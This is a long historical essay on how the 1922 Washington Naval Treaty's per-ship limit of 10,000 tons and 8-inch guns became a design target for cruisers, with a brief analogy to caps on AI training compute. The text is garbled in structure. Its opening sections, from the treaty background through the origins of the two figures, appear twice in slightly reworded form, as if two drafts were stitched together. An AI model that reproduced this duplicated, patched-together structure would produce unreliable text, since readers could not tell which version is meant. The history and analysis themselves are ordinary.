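# Treaty cruisers: how a 10,000-ton, 8-inch limit became a design target, and whether caps on AI would do the same

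## What the 1922 treaty limited, and where 10,000 tons and 8 inches came from

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to limit their fleets. It fixed the number and total tonnage of each power's capital ships, the big armoured battleships and battlecruisers that formed the line of battle. For cruisers, which were smaller and faster, it set only a maximum size of 10,000 tons per ship and a maximum gun calibre (the width of the bore) of 8 inches. Each navy could build as many cruisers as it could pay for. Most of the leading navies then designed cruisers at or near these limits, and naval writers call these ships treaty cruisers. In 1930, in London, the powers divided cruisers into heavy and light and capped the total tonnage of each.

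People often cite treaty cruisers as an example of a limit that became a target. A compute cap, which would ban training AI models with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, could take the same form by limiting each model but not how many models a developer trains. The worry is that rivals who might have stopped lower would all build up to the cap.

### Cruisers and the conference

Cruisers looked for the enemy's fleet, hunted its merchant ships and protected their own side's, work for which battleships were too slow and too valuable. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation at Washington, argued early in the conference that a country with long coastlines and a scattered empire needed cruisers to defend its trade routes. *Naval Limitation* (1921), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, added a suggestion that such ships should be of a light type, useless in the line of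 battle but invaluable for convoys and scouting. The limit that the powers agreed a few days later was much higher than this work required.

The cost of an arms race and rivalry in the Pacific brought the governments together. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates feared what an arms race would do to the economy, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that a treaty would require the Americans to shrink the fleet that threatened Japan. In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American naval writer described the aim as better conditions in the Far East, which would make a Pacific war less likely and so allow a general limitation of armaments.

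The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the US Navy, proposed letting the American and British battle fleets grow to 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese to 600,000, according to the essay *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, instead proposed that all the countries keep their fleets at roughly their existing size.

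The powers largely accepted his plan for capital ships. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, the powers agreed to lay down no capital ships for ten years.

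### What Articles XI and XII covered

The treaty limited cruisers in two short articles, neither of which contains the word "cruiser". Article XI barred the signatories from acquiring or building any warship over 10,000 tons standard displacement, or having one built for them or within their jurisdiction, except for capital ships and aircraft carriers. The rule did not cover troop transports and supply ships that were not built as fighting ships. Article XII barred guns larger than 8 inches in calibre on any warship "hereafter laid down", other than capital ships, so ships already laid down were exempt. Article XV applied the same limits to warships that a signatory's shipyards built for foreign customers.

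The limits on cruisers mattered because of how the treaty defined a capital ship. For ships built after the treaty, the term covered any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. A 10,500-ton cruiser was therefore legally a capital ship, though far weaker than a battleship. A navy could not begin building it until the ten-year pause ended, and then had to count its tonnage against the battle fleet's total. Cruisers within both limits faced neither restriction. This difference in treatment shaped what naval staffs wanted to order as much as the limits themselves did.

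| Class of ship | Largest ship, standard displacement | Largest gun | Total for the United States and the British Empire, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons (two ships could reach 33,000) | 8 inches | 135,000 tons |
| Cruisers and all smaller warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | None |

Standard displacement was a new measure. Before 1922 each navy rated its ships by its own convention, and completed ships kept their old national ratings under the treaty. For new ships, the drafters defined standard displacement as the weight of the vessel complete, manned and ready for sea, including ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water, but not fuel or reserve boiler water. They set the ton at 2,240 pounds, so 10,000 tons equaled 10,160 metric tons.

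The treaty's measure of a ship's weight left out fuel. The British cruiser *Hawkins* weighed roughly 9,800 tons by that measure and over 12,000 with full tanks. A navy with an ocean to cross could therefore carry more oil to increase its ships' range without giving up guns or armour to stay within the limit, though the bigger hull that held the oil did count towards it.

The treaty did not require navies to prove their cruisers' tonnage. The signatories promised to send one another the standard displacement and main dimensions of each replacement capital ship and carrier, when they laid the keel and again on completion. They made a similar promise about warships they built for countries outside the treaty. They agreed to no such exchange for their own cruisers, and each navy measured the displacement of its own ships.

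### Per-ship limits and total limits

The table's last two columns show different kinds of limit. A per-ship limit, which diplomats called qualitative, restricts the size or guns of each ship. A total limit, which they called quantitative, restricts the number or combined tonnage of ships in a class. The treaty set both kinds for capital ships and carriers, but only a per-ship limit for cruisers.

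The choice matters because, under a total limit, building larger ships means building fewer of them. With 135,000 tons allowed for carriers, the United States could have five ships of 27,000 tons or nine of 15,000. Cruisers had no total limit, so only a navy's budget discouraged it from making each one as large as the treaty allowed.

From the first day of the carrier talks, delegates treated the largest permitted carrier as the ordinary one. *Washington Conference*, a press cable in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, reports on the committee's meeting at the end of December 1921. Admiral Acton of Italy objected that the tonnage on offer would give his country only one carrier, when it needed two so that one would always be in commission. Katō asked for three carriers and a total of 81,000 tons, which is exactly three ships of the maximum 27,000 tons. The Anglo-American allotment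 of 135,000 tons is exactly five. The delegates were bargaining and nobody was yet ordering ships, so these figures are weak evidence of what the navies would build.

### Why the number of cruisers stayed free

Hughes had wanted to limit total tonnage in every class. His opening proposal of 12 November 1921 made capital-ship tonnage the measure of a navy's strength and gave each power a proportionate allowance of "auxiliary combatant craft", which included cruisers, destroyers and submarines. He repeated the principle some days later in a telegram to Tokyo (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). But he had also decided that the conference would agree on capital ships first and then take up "the whole question of auxiliary craft".

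France had settled for a small battle fleet and wanted something in return. *France Accepts Ratio*, a cable of 20 December in Papers Past, reported that the French government accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships but refused the same proportion for defensive ships such as cruisers and submarines. According to a further cable in Papers Past, the French delegate Albert Sarraut then told the naval committee that his cabinet could accept no limit below 90,000 tons for submarines and 330,000 for other auxiliary craft. The correspondent, a hostile observer, speculated that Paris was wrecking the talks on purpose to extract a British promise of military support.

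The French figure of 330,000 tons ended the attempt to limit total auxiliary tonnage because a limit that high would hardly have restrained anyone. Under the capital-ship ratio, the United States and Britain each had three times the French tonnage. If they had applied the same ratio to auxiliaries, each would have been entitled to 990,000 tons, close to double the tonnage of its battle fleet.

Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, traces the failure to Britain rather than France, because Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the Americans or the Japanese would accept. An anonymous account on the site Weapons and Warfare gives the same figure, which it attributes to Admiral John Jellicoe, who had toured the empire in 1919 and 1920. But it holds that French resistance defeated the American plan and that Britain merely benefited.

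The dated cables favour the French explanation for how the talks broke down. Britain's requirement for 70 cruisers would probably have caused trouble anyway. At 10,000 tons each, they would have totalled 700,000 tons, a third more than Britain's whole capital ship allowance, and even 70 small cruisers would have been a very large entitlement for others to match. American resolve was not firm either. The Evening Post quoted an American spokesman as saying that auxiliary tonnage mattered less than capital ships.

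The official report of New Zealand's delegate, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records that the American proposal to reduce auxiliary fleets to a fixed ratio could be adopted only for carriers. With no limit on total tonnage for the other types, the delegates had only a maximum size for each ship left to agree on, and they settled it quickly. At the same sitting that dealt with carriers, someone proposed a limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for cruisers. Katō agreed for Japan and Acton for Italy, and only the French had to wait for instructions.

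Katō added the condition that large merchant ships would also need attention if the limits were to be effective, since a navy could arm a fast liner and use it as a cruiser. The chairman postponed discussion of this. In the treaty, the powers agreed to make no peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, beyond stiffening their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches.

### Where the two figures came from

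One explanation traces the figures to the British navy and another to the American. The correspondent who cabled the committee's official account did not name the person who proposed them. The place to look for the name is the minutes of the committee's 21 meetings, which the U.S. Naval War College (1921) printed. Without a name, the case for either navy rests on the ships it had or was planning.

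Naval Gazing gives the British explanation, that the limit followed the *Hawkins* class. Britain had laid these cruisers down during the First World War to hunt raiders on the open ocean, and they were unusually large, just under 10,000 tons, with 7.5-inch guns. They were also nearly new, so British delegates would have been reluctant to accept a limit that ruled them out. In 1930 the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that two of the ships would reach replacement age in 1934 and 1935, and distinguished them from two more whose completion had been delayed after the war (Hansard, 1930).

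The British explanation accounts well for the tonnage but badly for the gun. A limit of 7.5 inches would have covered the *Hawkins* class, but the powers chose 8. Britain also didn't strictly need a 10,000-ton ceiling to keep those ships. The treaty let it retain the battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, although no new capital ship could exceed 35,000, and the delegates could have exempted four cruisers in the same way. But at Washington, an exception for one power could lead to concessions to others. Britain obtained the right to build two new battleships with 16-inch guns because the Americans and the Japanese already had such ships, and a list of exempt British cruisers would have invited similar claims. A ceiling just above the largest modern cruiser afloat avoided that dispute, and I think this is the best argument for the British explanation.

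## What the 1922 treaty limited, and where 10,000 tons and 8 inches came from

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It fixed the number and total tonnage of each power's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). For cruisers, which were smaller and faster, it limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and the calibre (bore width) of its guns, to 8 inches. Each navy could build as many cruisers as it could pay for. Most of the leading navies then designed cruisers at or near these limits, which naval writers call treaty cruisers. In London in 1930, the powers divided cruisers into heavy and light and capped the total tonnage of each.

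Treaty cruisers are often cited as an example of a limit that became a target. A compute cap would ban training AI models with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Like the cruiser limit, it could restrict each model without restricting how many a developer trains. The worry is that rivals who might have stopped below the cap would all build up to it.

### Cruisers and the conference

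Cruisers searched for the enemy's fleet, hunted its merchant ships and protected their own side's, work for which battleships were too slow and too valuable. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation at Washington, argued early in the conference that a country with long coastlines and a scattered empire needed cruisers to defend its trade routes. *Naval Limitation* (1921), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, also suggested that such ships should be light, useless in the line of battle but invaluable for convoys and scouting. The powers soon agreed on a limit well above what that work seems to require.

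The cost of an arms race and rivalry in the Pacific brought the governments together. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates feared what an arms race would do to the economy, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that a treaty would require the Americans to shrink the fleet that threatened Japan. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American view from just after the conference, argued that better conditions in the Far East would make a Pacific war less likely and so allow a general limit on armaments.

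The US Navy's General Board, an advisory panel of senior officers, proposed letting the American and British battle fleets grow to 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese to 600,000, according to the essay *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes instead proposed that all the navies stay at roughly their existing size.

The powers largely accepted his plan for capital ships. The treaty, whose text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. The powers also agreed to lay down no capital ships for ten years, with a few listed exceptions.

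### What Articles XI and XII covered

The cruiser rules are in two short articles, neither of which contains the word "cruiser". In Article XI the signatories agreed that "No vessel of war exceeding 10,000 tons" standard displacement, other than a capital ship or aircraft carrier, would be "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any of them. The article exempted troop transports and supply ships not built as fighting ships. Article XII said that no warship "hereafter laid down", except capital ships, "shall carry a gun with a calibre in excess of 8 inches", so the gun limit did not apply to existing ships. Article XV applied the same limits to warships that a signatory's shipyards built for foreign customers.

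The limit constrained cruisers because of how the treaty defined a capital ship. For ships built after the treaty, the term covered any warship, except aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. A 10,500-ton cruiser therefore legally counted as a capital ship. In most cases, a navy could not begin building one until the ten-year pause ended, and after that it had to count the ship's tonnage against the limit for its battle fleet. Neither restriction applied to a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns.

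| Class of ship | Largest ship, standard displacement | Largest gun | Total for the United States and the British Empire, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons (two ships could reach 33,000) | 8 inches | 135,000 tons |
| Cruisers and all smaller warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | None |

Each navy had been rating its ships by its own convention, so the treaty set a common measure of weight for new ships, called standard displacement. This was the weight of the vessel complete, manned and ready for sea, including ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water but not fuel or reserve boiler water. Ships already completed kept their old national ratings. The treaty's ton was 2,240 pounds, so 10,000 tons came to 10,160 metric tons.

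The British cruiser *Hawkins* weighed roughly 9,800 tons by the treaty's measure and over 12,000 with full tanks. Because fuel didn't count, a navy with an ocean to cross could carry more oil without giving up guns or armour to stay within the limit, though the bigger hull that held the oil did count.

The treaty provided little means of checking compliance. The signatories agreed to tell one another the standard displacement and main dimensions of each replacement capital ship and aircraft carrier, and of any warship they built for a country outside the treaty. They made no such agreement for their own cruisers, and each navy measured the displacement of its own ships.

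### Per-ship limits and total limits

A per-ship limit, which diplomats called qualitative, caps the size or guns of each ship. A total limit, which they called quantitative, caps the number or combined tonnage of a class. The 1922 treaty set both kinds of limit for capital ships and carriers, but only a per-ship limit for cruisers.

A limit on total tonnage forces a navy to choose between larger ships and more ships. The United States was allowed 135,000 tons of carriers, which could be five ships of 27,000 tons or nine of 15,000. Cruisers had no total limit, so only cost discouraged a navy from making each one as large as the rules allowed.

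Even in the carrier talks, delegates counted in ships of the maximum size. A press cable in Papers Past's *Washington Conference*, from New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes the naval committee's work at the end of December 1921. Admiral Acton of Italy objected that the proposed tonnage would give his country only one carrier, when it needed two to keep one always in commission. Katō asked for three carriers and a total of 81,000 tons, which is exactly three ships at the proposed maximum of 27,000 tons. The 135,000 tons allotted to the Americans and the British each is exactly five. The delegates were bargaining rather than ordering ships, so these figures prove little about what the navies meant to build. They do suggest that once a maximum was proposed, admirals quickly began to plan around ships of that size.

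### Why the number of cruisers stayed free

Hughes had wanted totals for the lesser ships too. His opening proposal of 12 November 1921 used capital-ship tonnage to measure a navy's strength and gave each power an allowance of "auxiliary combatant craft", which included cruisers, destroyers and submarines, in proportion to that tonnage. He repeated the principle some days later in a telegram to Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. But he had decided that the conference would agree on capital ships before it took up "the whole question of auxiliary craft".

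*France Accepts Ratio*, a cable of 20 December in Papers Past, reported that the French government had agreed to a modest 175,000 tons of capital ships but refused the same proportion for defensive ships such as cruisers and submarines. Albert Sarraut, a French delegate, then told the naval committee that his cabinet could accept no limit below 90,000 tons for submarines and 330,000 for other auxiliary craft, according to another cable in Papers Past. The correspondent, a hostile observer, speculated that Paris hoped to use the deadlock to extract a security pact from Britain.

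Under the capital-ship ratio, the United States and Britain each had three times the French tonnage. With a French allowance of 330,000 tons for auxiliaries, the same ratio would have allowed each of them 990,000 tons, close to double the tonnage of its battle fleet. A total limit that high would hardly have restrained anyone.

Sources disagree about whether France or Britain was to blame for the failure. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, blames Britain, which believed it needed 70 cruisers to police the empire, far more than the Americans or the Japanese wanted it to have. An anonymous account on the site Weapons and Warfare also gives the figure of 70, attributing it to Admiral John Jellicoe, who had toured the empire in 1919 and 1920. But it says that French resistance defeated the American plan and that Britain merely benefited.

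The dated cables favour the French explanation for how the talks broke down. Britain's requirement for seventy cruisers would probably have caused trouble anyway, because at 10,000 tons each they would total 700,000 tons, a third more than Britain's entire capital ship allowance. American resolve was not firm either. Two days after the French reply, the Evening Post reported an American spokesman's remark that auxiliary tonnage mattered less than capital ships.

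New Zealand's delegate wrote in his official report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, that the American proposal to reduce auxiliary fleets to a fixed ratio could be adopted only for aircraft carriers. For cruisers, that left a maximum size for each ship to agree on, and most of the delegates agreed to it at once. When the committee debated limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns at the end of December, Katō accepted for Japan and Acton for Italy, and only the French had to wait for instructions.

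Katō accepted but suggested that large merchant ships would also need attention if the limits were to be effective, presumably because a navy could arm a fast liner and use it as a cruiser. The chairman postponed the question. In the treaty, the powers agreed to make no peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, beyond stiffening their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches.

### Where the two figures came from

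The correspondent who cabled the committee's official account of that debate did not say who proposed the figures. The place to look for the name is the minutes of the committee's 21 meetings, which the U.S. Naval War College (1921) printed. Without the name, the case for a British or an American origin rests on the ships each navy had or was planning.

Naval Gazing gives the British explanation, which is that the limit was based on the *Hawkins* class. Britain had laid down these cruisers during the First World War to hunt raiders on the open ocean. They were unusually large, at just under 10,000 tons, and carried 7.5-inch guns. They were also nearly new in 1922. The First Lord of the Admiralty later told the House of Commons that two of them would reach replacement age in 1934 and 1935, and that conditions after the war had delayed the completion of two more (Hansard, 1930). British delegates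 would have been unhappy with a limit that excluded the Navy's newest big cruisers.

This explains the tonnage limit well but the gun limit poorly, since a limit of 7.5 inches would have covered the *Hawkins* class and the powers chose 8. Britain could also have kept the ships under a lower tonnage ceiling if the delegates had listed them as exceptions. The treaty let it keep the battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, although no new capital ship could exceed 35,000. But a list of exempt British cruisers would have invited similar claims from other powers, just as Britain had obtained the right to build two new battleships with 16-inch guns to counterbalance American and Japanese ships of that kind. A ceiling just above the *Hawkins* class avoided that argument.

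American cruiser designs were close to both limits before the treaty. The US Navy's newest cruisers, the *Omaha* class, were fairly small, but from 1919 its designers were drawing larger ones, according to Shipscribe, a site that reproduces the plans. One sketch there, from October 1919, has seven 8-inch guns on 10,000 tons. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Sketch for a "33-knot Scout" Cruiser*, from January 1921, has eight 8-inch guns on 10,250 tons.

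In March 1921, eight months before the conference, the designers gave the General Board five alternatives. Their starting point carried eight 8-inch guns at 34.5 knots on 12,000 tons, and the Navy considered it too large to be affordable, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. One alternative kept the guns and speed but gave up most of the armour to reach 10,000 tons. American designers had therefore already combined the weight and gun size of the later treaty, and knew what a ship of that size had to sacrifice.

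The sketches match the treaty limit less closely than they seem to, because they give normal displacement, which included part of the fuel. The March 1921 ship would have measured less than 10,000 tons under the treaty's definition, so the treaty allowed a somewhat bigger ship. A drawing in the Navy's files also doesn't show that anyone at the conference took the number from it.

The 10,000-ton figure had a third source, the Versailles Treaty. A thread on the Alternate History forum, *AHC/WI*, reproduces a passage from Norman Friedman's book *British Cruisers* about a French admiral, Grasset. He argued that because the treaty limited the Germans to 10,000 tons, France should outdo them by building 10,000-ton cruisers with 7-inch or 8-inch guns. France had not yet ordered any such ship. The passage is undated and second-hand, but Grasset's argument probably predates the Washington treaty,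 since he would have had little reason to cite Versailles if Washington had already set the figure.

On this evidence, no single navy's ship explains the limit. The *Hawkins* class probably kept the tonnage limit from being set lower, since Britain had little reason to accept less, but American or French intentions explain the 8-inch gun better than British ones do. The resulting limit was near the top of what any of the powers was then considering for a cruiser. Frederic Dreyer, a British naval officer, saw a danger in Grasset's reasoning, because if each navy responded to the others with larger cruisers, Britain would not be able to build enough of them. He regretted that the *Hawkins* class had started this process.

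## Why navies built up to the limit

Dreyer's fear proved well founded. Between signing the Washington treaty in February 1922 and the London treaty in April 1930, the five powers laid down 59 cruisers. They declared 42 of these at between 9,000 and 10,000 tons. Of the cruisers they had begun between 1914 and the Washington conference, only the *Hawkins* class came that close to 10,000 tons.

### From ceiling to target

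The treaty set no total limit on cruisers, so a larger cruiser cost a navy more money but used up no quota. Each increase in size up to 10,000 tons made a better ship. Anything heavier counted as a capital ship, and the treaty paused construction of those for ten years.

With battleship construction paused, a 10,000-ton cruiser was the most powerful gun-armed ship that most navies could start, and it took on some of the battleship's importance. The historian William Braisted (1991) records in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that the US Navy's General Board ranked such cruisers second only to capital ships.

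A smaller cruiser that met one built to the limit would probably lose. The weight of a shell grows roughly with the cube of its calibre, so an 8-inch shell weighed about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one. It also flew further and went through thicker armour. A bigger hull had room for more guns and fuel. The strength of each ship mattered more on trade routes, where cruisers often worked alone and far from help, than in a fleet, where weak ships could shelter behind strong ones.

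Some officers doubted how much the bigger gun was worth. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, estimated in 1929 that a 6-inch gun should be rated at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. According to Braisted, he reasoned that a crew loading by hand could fire 6-inch guns fast enough to deliver the same weight of shell, and that the smaller gun was just as effective at normal battle ranges. On that view, the 8-inch gun's advantage was at long range. But a ship with 6-inch guns had to survive the approach before its faster fire could help, and a naval staff could not choose in advance the range at which its captains would fight.

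Naval staffs also had to choose before they knew what ships they would face. A cruiser took about three years to build and served for around twenty, and the treaty did not require navies to report the size of cruisers under construction. But every staff knew the largest cruiser a rival could lawfully own. The General Board planned against what its rivals were entitled to build. In April 1924 it warned that other countries were laying down large cruisers with 8-inch guns, and asked for sixteen of its own. No power had yet begun a 10,000-ton cruiser. Japan was building four ships with guns of about 8 inches, each declared at 7,100 tons, and the larger British and Japanese ships were still only planned.

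Each side could then regard its own orders as a reply to the other's. A British comment reprinted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1924) attributed the American programme to open competition with the Royal Navy. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald had assured a Member of Parliament that there was "absolutely no connection" between Britain's five new cruisers and American policy. The *Naval and Military Record*, a British service paper, thought he was assuming too much.

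A navy could build these ships without liking them. Fifteen years later, a contributor to the Institute's journal contrasted the popular *Hawkins* with *Cornwall*, one of Britain's first treaty cruisers, which was merely a "necessary evil" (U.S. Naval Institute (1939)). Critics had nicknamed the *Cornwall* type "tin-clads", which the contributor thought a little unfair because earlier cruisers had not been much better armoured.

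For Britain, with an empire to patrol, the best outcome was probably for every navy to build modest cruisers and spend the savings on building more of them. The worst was to own modest cruisers while rivals owned big ones. Game theorists call this an assurance game: each player would take the cheaper option if it could be sure the others would too, and takes the more expensive one because it can't be sure. The 1922 treaty did not assure Britain that its rivals would build below 10,000 tons. Once a single strong rival preferred the big ship whatever anyone else did, Britain's preference for smaller ones had little bearing on what it should order.

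### Parity and the budget vote

There were also domestic arguments for building up to the limit. On 29 March 1922, seven weeks after the treaty was signed, the US Navy's General Board set out a naval policy for the treaty years. It proposed applying the 5:5:3 ratio between American, British and Japanese capital ships to every other class of warship, although the treaty required this only for carriers. Within each class, it wanted superior guns and long range.

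The ratio gave the Navy a measure that congressmen could follow without knowing much about ships. Using the ratio required a unit to count in, and the treaty-sized cruiser was the obvious one. When the House of Representatives asked in May 1924 how the fleets compared, Curtis Wilbur, the Secretary of the Navy, replied that the United States would need 21 cruisers of 10,000 tons to reach 5:3 with Japan.

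Admirals probably also found the largest permitted ship easier to justify than a smaller one. An admiral who asked for 10,000 tons could say that five governments had just agreed to the figure, while one who asked for 8,000 would have had to explain why American crews should go to sea in something weaker than the treaty allowed their opponents. Legislators could not always judge the finer points of design. In January 1927 Representative Burton French, who opposed more cruisers, argued that the United States already had more cruiser tonnage than Britain, but his total included ships the Navy had decommissioned, among them *Olympia*, Admiral Dewey's flagship in the war of 1898.

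When politicians economised, they cut the number of ships and left the size alone. The Royal Navy planned 17 big cruisers, eight of them to start in 1924, and the first Labour government approved five, all full-size. The US Navy's General Board asked for twelve cruisers in 1923. The Navy Department cut the request to eight before it went to Congress, which authorised all eight in December 1924, at 10,000 tons and more than $10 million each.

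This is weaker evidence about legislators than it seems, because the admirals had given them few other options. In hearings in March 1922, members of the General Board discussed whether to request only what Congress was likely to grant. The prevailing opinion was that the Navy should keep asking for the full amount, even if it received much less.

### What the five navies laid down

The table lists the cruiser classes that the five powers began building between the two treaties. The tonnages are the standard displacements each navy declared, rounded, and some ships weighed more than declared. The table omits three special-purpose ships: a British minelayer, a French minelayer and a French training cruiser.

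| Navy | Class and number begun | Laid down | Declared tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | *Kent*, 7 (two for Australia) | 1924–25 | 9,800 | 8 × 8-inch |
| | *London*, 4 | 1926–27 | 9,850 | 8 × 8-inch |
| | *Norfolk*, 2 | 1927 | 9,950 | 8 × 8-inch |
| | *York* and *Exeter*, 2 | 1927–28 | 8,250 and 8,400 | 6 × 8-inch |
| United States | *Pensacola*, 2 | 1926–27 | 9,100 | 10 × 8-inch |
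| | *Northampton*, 6 | 1928 | 9,050 | 9 × 8-inch |
| | *Portland*, 2 | 1930 | 9,800 | 9 × 8-inch |
| Japan | *Sendai*, 3 | 1922 | 5,200 | 7 × 5.5-inch |
| | *Yubari*, 1 | 1922 | 2,900 | 6 × 5.5-inch |
| | *Furutaka*, 2 | 1922 | 7,100 | 6 × 7.9-inch |
| | *Aoba*, 2 | 1924 | 7,100 | 6 × 7.9-inch |
| | *Myoko*, 4 | 1924–25 | 10,000 | 10 × 7.9-inch |
| | *Takao*, 4 | 1927–28 | 9,850 | 10 × 8-inch |
| France | *Duguay-Trouin*, 3 | 1922–23 | 7,250 | 8 × 6.1-inch |
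| | *Duquesne*, 2 | 1924–25 | 10,000 | 8 × 8-inch |
| | *Suffren*, 4 | 1926–29 | 10,000 | 8 × 8-inch |
| Italy | *Trento*, 2 | 1925 | 10,000 | 8 × 8-inch |
| | *Giussano*, 4 | 1928 | 5,100 | 8 × 6-inch |
| | *Zara*, 3 | 1929–30 | 10,000 | 8 × 8-inch |

Of the 59 ships, 42 (71 per cent) were within 10 per cent of the tonnage limit. None of the first eleven, begun by early 1924, exceeded 7,300 tons. Of the 48 begun from September 1924, when Britain laid down the first of the *Kent* class, 42 reached at least 9,000 tons.

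The result depends somewhat on the cutoff and on which ships are counted. Narrowing the band from 10 per cent to 5 would exclude eight American ships that came out light, at just over 9,000 tons, and lower the share from 71 per cent to 58. Keeping the 10 per cent band but adding the three special-purpose ships to the total would lower it to 68 per cent. More ships came close to the gun limit than to the tonnage limit. Forty-eight of the 59 carried guns of 7.9 or 8 inches, including six that were well short of 10,000 tons.

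Bunching means that more designs fall just under a limit than one would expect without it. A high share of designs near the limit doesn't prove bunching, because navies might have built ships of about 10,000 tons anyway. When bunching does occur, some designers may have stopped at the limit when they would otherwise have gone higher, while others may have moved up to it when they would have been content with less. Only the second kind of movement makes the limit a target, and the two can't be distinguished from the table alone.

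The United States was the last of the five navies to lay down a full-size 8-inch cruiser, although its General Board had been calling for such ships since 1922. In 1927, by Braisted's count, the British Empire was building thirteen and Japan had eight building or projected. France had begun or paid for three by the start of that year, and Italy two. The United States had laid down two of the eight that Congress had authorised. Congress then authorised fifteen more, which brought the American total to 23 built, building or authorised by February 1929.

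Leo Marriott argues in *Treaty Cruisers* (2005) that navies treated the maximum as a minimum. This is true of every cruiser France built after 1923 to fight alongside a fleet. It is too strong a claim for all five navies, since 17 of their 59 ships fell well below the maximum.

### Ships that stayed below the limit

Nine of the seventeen are early ships, and they provide little evidence either way. The *Sendai* class and *Yubari* were light cruisers from programmes Japan had drawn up before the conference. French designers had also begun work on *Duguay-Trouin* before the conference. *Furutaka* and her sister ship seem to come from a Japanese plan for scout cruisers of the same period, which is why they carried 8-inch guns on 7,100 tons.

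France and Japan both moved to larger cruisers soon after choosing to build smaller ones, which is the best evidence in the table that the limit drew designs upward. France laid down the last ship of the *Duguay-Trouin* class, of 7,250 tons with 6.1-inch guns, in August 1923. In October 1924 it laid down *Duquesne*, of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japan began the two *Aoba*s, which repeated the *Furutaka* formula, early in 1924. By the end of the year it had started on the *Myoko* class, with ten guns instead of six and a declared weight 40 per cent higher.

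The *Giussano* class is a clearer exception, because Italy designed it well after the treaty. These four ships carried 6-inch guns on about 5,100 tons and had almost no armour, which made them faster. Italy sized them to catch the large, fast destroyers that France was building, a job for which a 10,000-ton ship would have been slower and more expensive. A year after laying down the *Giussano* class, Italy laid down the *Zara* class at the full 10,000 tons.

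*York* and *Exeter* are the most important exceptions because Britain designed them as direct alternatives to the 10,000-ton ship. The Royal Navy called its big cruisers the "A" type and planned a "B" type of 8,250 tons with six 8-inch guns instead of eight. It could build six B ships with the tonnage of five A ships, and it wanted the extra ship because it had so many stations to fill.

Suppose a navy has 80,000 tons to spend, and takes the costs per ship that British officials estimated in 1929.

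| | *Kent* type | *York* type |
|---|---|---|
| Tons per ship | 10,000 | 8,250 |
| Ships from 80,000 tons | 8 | 9, with 5,750 tons left over |
| Total of 8-inch guns | 64 | 54 |
| Estimated cost per ship | £2.18 million | £1.80 million |
| Total cost | £17.4 million | £16.2 million |
| Cost per gun | £273,000 | £300,000 |

The squadron of larger ships mounts ten more guns than nine *Yorks*. A tenth *York* would stretch the budget to 82,500 tons and £18 million, and the *Yorks* would still have four fewer guns. Both types cost almost exactly £218 a ton. The advantage of the *York* type was one or two extra ships, which are worth much more to a navy that must be in many places at once than to one that expects to fight other cruisers.

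Britain had more use for extra hulls than any other power, but it built only two B ships against thirteen of the A type. Peacetime budget cuts and politics ended the B series, so it's hard to say whether the Navy would otherwise have built more. The Admiralty was willing to go below the tonnage limit to get more ships, but it kept the 8-inch gun on the B type because it would not send out a new cruiser with a smaller gun than its rivals had.

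The treaty also did not give Britain a fixed tonnage to divide up in this way. A British planner in the 1920s could order the better ship now and hope for more money next year.

### "Treaty Cruisers", September 1931

"Treaty Cruisers," in the September 1931 issue of *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, is the fullest contemporary account of why navies built up to the limit. The writer, an American, thought poorly of these cruisers and wanted to explain why his own navy was building them anyway.

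He begins from the British strategist Julian Corbett, who argued that the battle fleet should win command of the sea and cruisers should use it to stop the enemy's trade and protect their own side's. That work calls for many ships, and Corbett noted that the more numerous cruisers are, the weaker each will be. The World War seemed to bear this out. The old armoured cruiser had proved too slow to catch light cruisers and too weak to face battlecruisers, and navies were turning to fast ships with 6-inch guns. Then the conference created a 10,000-ton, 8-inch type that no navy could afterwards do without. The writer held that nothing in European navies' war experience justified it.

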